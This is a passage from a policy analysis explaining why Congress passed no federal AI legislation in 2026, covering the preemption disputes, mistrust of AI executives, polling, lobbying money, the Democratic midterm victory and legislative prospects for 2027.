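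No single committee is in charge of AI, because the subject touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection. Guthrie, for example, endorsed the idea of a kill switch in October, but he chairs Energy and Commerce, and Lieu's kill switch bill was in Homeland Security. Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI with the power to subpoena witnesses, which could have collected the evidence in one place. But select committees usually cannot send bills to the floor, so the existing committees would probably still have had to approve any legislation.

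Congress has also failed to agree on technology when it had plenty of time. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (April 2026) points to Congress's record of getting stuck on privacy and social media. The short calendar is therefore a much better explanation for why nothing passed before November than for why the parties were so far apart.

A bill that got through the committees would still have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, where ending debate on most legislation takes 60 of the 100 members. Republicans controlled both chambers but held fewer than 60 Senate seats, and many Democrats would not support preemption. The bill would then have gone to Trump, who preferred voluntary promises. Basu judged in September that consensus on federal regulation was "almost unimaginable this year", and probably until early 2029, whichever party won Congress. Trump's term ends in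 January 2029.

### Mistrust of AI executives

Two of the leading AI developers asked for legislation in 2026, which usually helps a bill, but many politicians trusted them less afterwards. On 24 October, Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see the industry's leaders as a political liability. Even officials who favour AI wished these leaders would stop talking and build their products safely.

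Some complaints were about competence. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said that executives were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public, and that he could hardly imagine a group more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Lawmakers said that the same executive would promise prosperity and warn of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei to complain of his "panic-inducing commentary" and told him that his instinct was to "wreak havoc on the public SI discourse". (SI is short for "super intelligence".)

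Altman declined to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Days later, Politico published an interview in which he said that society should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and for "people having the agency". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, objected to the remark, while Hashim and Irwin called it surprisingly candid. Altman seems to have been describing the kind of trade-off societies accept with cars: if many people are free to use a powerful technology, some harm will follow, but preventing all of it would deprive them of the benefits and the freedom.

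Khanna repeated what Altman had said about bad things and benefits but left out the part about agency. "You cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe," Khanna said. The omission is a little unfair to Altman, but it does not weaken Khanna's point about who decides how much harm is acceptable. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the test that led to the break-in at the company.

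Out of mistrust, Moreno wanted Amodei to stop frightening people, while Khanna wanted to take safety decisions away from the companies. Chris Murphy, Hawley's Democratic partner on the bill about agents, told Axios that his party should "make the AI industry's political money an issue". Some on the left also doubted that new laws were needed. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws.

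Distrust of the AI companies was as much a reason to regulate them as to ignore them. It did more harm by making it harder for them to broker an agreement. Many congressional offices lack the staff and technical knowledge to write a detailed bill. Anthropic had both and wrote one, but critics attacked the text and the company retreated from parts of it. Curi found that the retreat made Washington trust the company even less.

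### What voters wanted and how much they cared

The public largely agrees with the politicians about AI executives. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 74 percent of Americans do not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 91 percent thought the United States should establish safety guardrails for AI.

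That last figure shows less agreement than it seems to, because "guardrails" can mean almost anything. Sanders could cite those voters as support for a ban, and Obernolte could cite them as support for the FRONTIER Act. Even Trump has said AI needs a guardrail, which he described as a strong president. People who agree that there should be some rules can still disagree about preemption and about who should be able to switch off a model.

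Polls that asked what mattered most gave very different results. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, collected three from October:

| Poll | What it asked voters | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, national | The most important issue in deciding their vote, with a free choice of answer | Under 0.5 percent, counting data centres; 22 percent named the economy |
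| *New York Times*/Siena, battleground states | The same | Under 1 percent |
| Reuters/Ipsos | "The most important problem facing the US today" | 3 percent |

Hashim and colleagues stress that AI ranked above crime, gun policies and racism in the battleground poll. The ranking means little because the shares are so small. In a poll of 1,000 voters, half of one percent is five people, so one or two answers can move an issue several places.

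Campaigns treated AI as an issue that mattered. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic advertising, just behind foreign policy. In almost half of the key battleground races, the party's House campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in the guidance it posts for allied groups. One ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but most messages were about electricity bills, jobs and tax breaks for data centres. A member of Congress could address those worries with a bill on data centres, without voting on how developers test their agents.

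### Campaign money and lobbying

Transformer reported that Leading the Future, the pro-industry group that Brockman had given to, had raised more than $50 million by early 2026. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* says that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of the main fundraising operation for AI safety. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the first is a group's total and the second is a single gift. Both date from before most of the campaign.

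A later issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Anthropic also spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and more than OpenAI. AI companies spent much of their lobbying money trying to influence which law Congress should pass. Because Anthropic was asking for binding rules, the companies' heavy spending does not show that all of them were trying to stop a law.

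A well-funded group can influence a member of Congress's vote without spending anything in the member's district, if the member fears that it might. This effect is hard to measure and may have made some members cautious in 2026, but the public disagreements over preemption and a ban are enough to explain most of the deadlock.

### Which obstacles mattered most

Congress would probably not have passed a law even with more time in September. The bipartisan Senate bill on testing and reporting had no published text, and Democratic leaders disliked the main House bill. Greater trust in the executives would have helped their proposals, but Congress would still have had to decide what to do about state laws.

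Agreement on preemption might have helped a moderate bill pass. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and partial support from Guthrie, whose committee would handle it, and the dispute over state laws was the main obstacle. Trump did most to stop stronger measures, such as a ban or a licensing system, because he would probably have vetoed them even if Democrats had united behind them. His meeting with the executives on 29 September also gave Johnson the summit he had wanted and a set of voluntary promises he could cite instead of holding a vote.

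The lame-duck session gave Congress some of the time it had lacked, but by early December none of the main AI bills had become law. This is only a rough test of whether lack of time had been the obstacle, because the election had also changed the incentives. In October, Hashim and Irwin reported that Democrats feared Republicans would use the session to force through a bill of their choosing. Once Democrats had won, they had good reason to wait for January.

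### The November elections

Democrats won both houses on 3 November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) cites Associated Press reporting that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts had changed hands. One of the Senate seats was in Kansas, where Democrats had last won a Senate race in 1932.

Analysts disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The October polls support Hashim's view, although AI may have added to the worries about jobs and household bills that did influence votes. Voters' views were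 much clearer on specific ballot questions, with 40 of 41 jurisdictions voting against unchecked data centre development.

The morning after the vote, Hashim wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. On those provisional numbers, and if every member voted, they would need this much Republican help:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
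| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 29 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

The table assumes that no Democrat defects, which is optimistic for a party that includes both Sanders and business-friendly moderates. Even so, Democrats would need only four Republican senators, and Hawley, Curtis and Moreno have all criticised the industry in public. Overriding a veto would be much harder, so Democrats will almost certainly need Trump's signature.

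Hashim predicted that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, would pass in the first few months of 2027. He argued that election defeat would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump and might make Trump reconsider. He also thought members would fear the industry's campaign groups less, because Leading the Future had lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it entered, while safety groups did well. One loss in a landslide is weak evidence that the industry's money matters less, and the forecast about Trump is a guess. Basu's September forecast of deadlock until 2029 did not anticipate such a large majority, but it rested on Trump's veto power, which he still has.

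### What the new majority can do alone

From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills come to a vote. *TMT Companies Should Prepare for Post-Midterm Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that they can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and take testimony behind closed doors. Their Senate majority can also reject Trump's nominees. They can do all of this without his agreement. Another law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, notes that Congress has historically turned to investigations when divided government makes legislation harder to pass.

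Casar promised before the election that a Democratic House would call in the heads of AI companies. Executives can decline an invitation, as Altman did in September, but a subpoena would legally require them to comply. Committees could also demand unpublished records, such as messages between OpenAI staff from May and June, or the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. Obtaining these would partly address Kim's complaint that policymakers do not know how many incidents there have been.

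Enforcing a subpoena is harder than issuing one. Congress can refer a witness who defies it to the Justice Department, but Arnold & Porter's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* (2026) warns that Trump's Justice Department may be less likely to prosecute at a Democratic chair's request. Either chamber can also ask a court to order compliance. House Democrats did this several times after winning their majority in 2018, but such suits can take a long time. The remaining option is publicity, which should work fairly well on companies that sell to the public and have shareholders to reassure.

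The majority cannot by itself require a developer to report an incident, admit an inspector or switch off a model. It could attach such a requirement to a spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto, but he would still have to sign it.

### From the vote to early December

Democrats were still divided over AI after their win. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 6 November 2026) described several groups. Progressives wanted moratoriums and protection for workers, while moderates preferred pacing to a ban. Some members wanted to start with disclosure rules that California and New York already had, and others had taken up the safety groups' demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports. "There is no plan," one party insider said. "It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Many newly elected Democrats had no settled position.

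Congress was active over the following weeks but agreed on little. Sanders called AI a national emergency and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban. Members of both parties formed a new caucus on AI, according to Newsweek. In early December, senators questioned Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that Democrats think AI's rapid growth demands action. Lieu was preparing his safety bill, while Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, was planning a single large bill on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy.

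Cantwell is due to take over the Senate Commerce Committee in January. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will have to introduce them again.
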